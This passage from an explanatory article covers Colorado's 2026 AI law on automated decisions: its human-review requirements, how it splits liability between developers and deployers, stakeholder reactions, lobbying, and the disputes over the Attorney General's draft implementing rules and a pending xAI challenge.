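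The 2026 law dropped parts of the original act, but it sets specific requirements for human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and can't defer to the software. These requirements address the old complaint that reviewers just approve whatever the software decides, but they only help people who request a review after an unfavorable decision. The law now excludes software that blocks fraud, which addresses the banks' concern about declined cards.

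The liability clause settled the fight of August 2025 mostly in developers' favor. In the case of the restaurant chain with $200,000, the developer would owe only its 5 percent, or $50,000, and the applicants would collect $250,000 of their $1 million. If the chain had used the software in a way the developer never intended or advertised, the developer would generally owe nothing. But the law also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so the developer couldn't use its contract to make the restaurant pay its $50,000 share. People still can't sue under the new law, but they can sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law, and the court would use the clause to divide liability between the companies.

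### The verdicts, and the question of money

The ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Chamber both supported SB 189, which would have seemed unlikely a year earlier. Rodriguez said, "Everybody lost and everybody won," according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Saunders called the bill "meaningful progress".

The Colorado AFL-CIO both criticized and praised the bill. Its executive director, Dennis Dougherty, told a House committee, "This may be the best we can do right now," and said the law shouldn't be a model for other states. He had unsuccessfully asked sponsors to remove the right to cure (The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*). After the vote, Forseth praised the bill as "a good first step" on behalf of the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a consortium of unions and consumer groups. She singled out the "path to hold developers accountable", meaning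 the liability clause, which names developers as parties who can owe damages. The unions had won that clause but failed to preserve the duty to prevent discrimination. Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted yes and promised to return in 2027 with a bill that lets people sue.

Rodriguez told a Senate committee on May 5 that the 2024 Act couldn't withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending on AI policy. He offered no figure, and there appears to be no published total for spending on the Colorado law. The closest measure is a count by Axios Denver, quoted by Simon, which found that more than 100 companies and organizations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence SB 4 in August 2025, or three lobbyists for every two legislators.

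That is a large number for a six-day session, but it is a count of people, not dollars. It also includes everyone with an interest in the bill, including health-care companies and possibly some of its supporters. The national super PACs raised their money for elections, and nobody has traced any of it to this bill.

Money probably kept the fight going through three sessions, since few groups can afford to oppose a law for two years. It doesn't explain as well why so few high officials defended the Act. By June 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had signed a letter asking for a rewrite. Schools and state agencies worried about their own costs. Rodriguez gave another reason at the same hearing, that the Trump administration had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI". Even without company spending, the Act would have faced a hostile governor and, from late 2025, a hostile White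 House.

### Writing the rules

The bargaining then moved to Weiser's department. By January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect, the department must adopt rules on the notices that follow an unfavorable decision. It released a revised draft on October 6, 2026, and held a hearing on October 26, where technology, banking and other business groups asked for more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made the fullest list of requests in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), while acknowledging that the department had already made some constructive changes.

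| Subject | Draft rule | What the U.S. Chamber asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | January 1, 2027 | At least 12 months after final rules, a grace period, or staged dates |
| Where personal data came from | Name each source, such as a data broker or school | Name only the category of source |
| A person's score or rank | Disclose it on request | Disclose only the categories of data behind it |
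| Listing others who hold the data | Within 15 days | Only the direct supplier, within 45 days |

The largest dispute is over when software has "materially influenced" a decision. Suppose a program ranks an applicant 180th of 200, and a recruiter looks at the ranking and rejects her. Under the draft, the department would presume that the software influenced the decision, because the recruiter saw an output about her and her rejection matched it. The company could rebut this by showing, for example, that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information about her.

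Crenshaw objected that the presumption would also catch a careful recruiter who reached the software's conclusion on her own, so it "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". He has a point, because the statute covers software only if it affects the outcome, and a matching decision doesn't prove that it did. But only the recruiter's employer knows how she decided. New York City let employers judge for themselves whether their software was covered, and few posted audits. Colorado's draft would put the burden of proof on the company, though recruiters would have to take more notes.

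Crenshaw also asked for a lighter rule on human review, arguing that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. His argument omits the statute's language on weighing the evidence and not deferring to the software, so the text supports the department on this point more than he acknowledged.

The court case may give companies the extra time. xAI must ask for its injunction within 28 days after the department adopts the final rules, and it hadn't filed by mid-November. If the department adopted them on December 15, xAI would have until January 12. If the judge then took three months to rule, Weiser's office couldn't investigate anything a company did before late April 2027.
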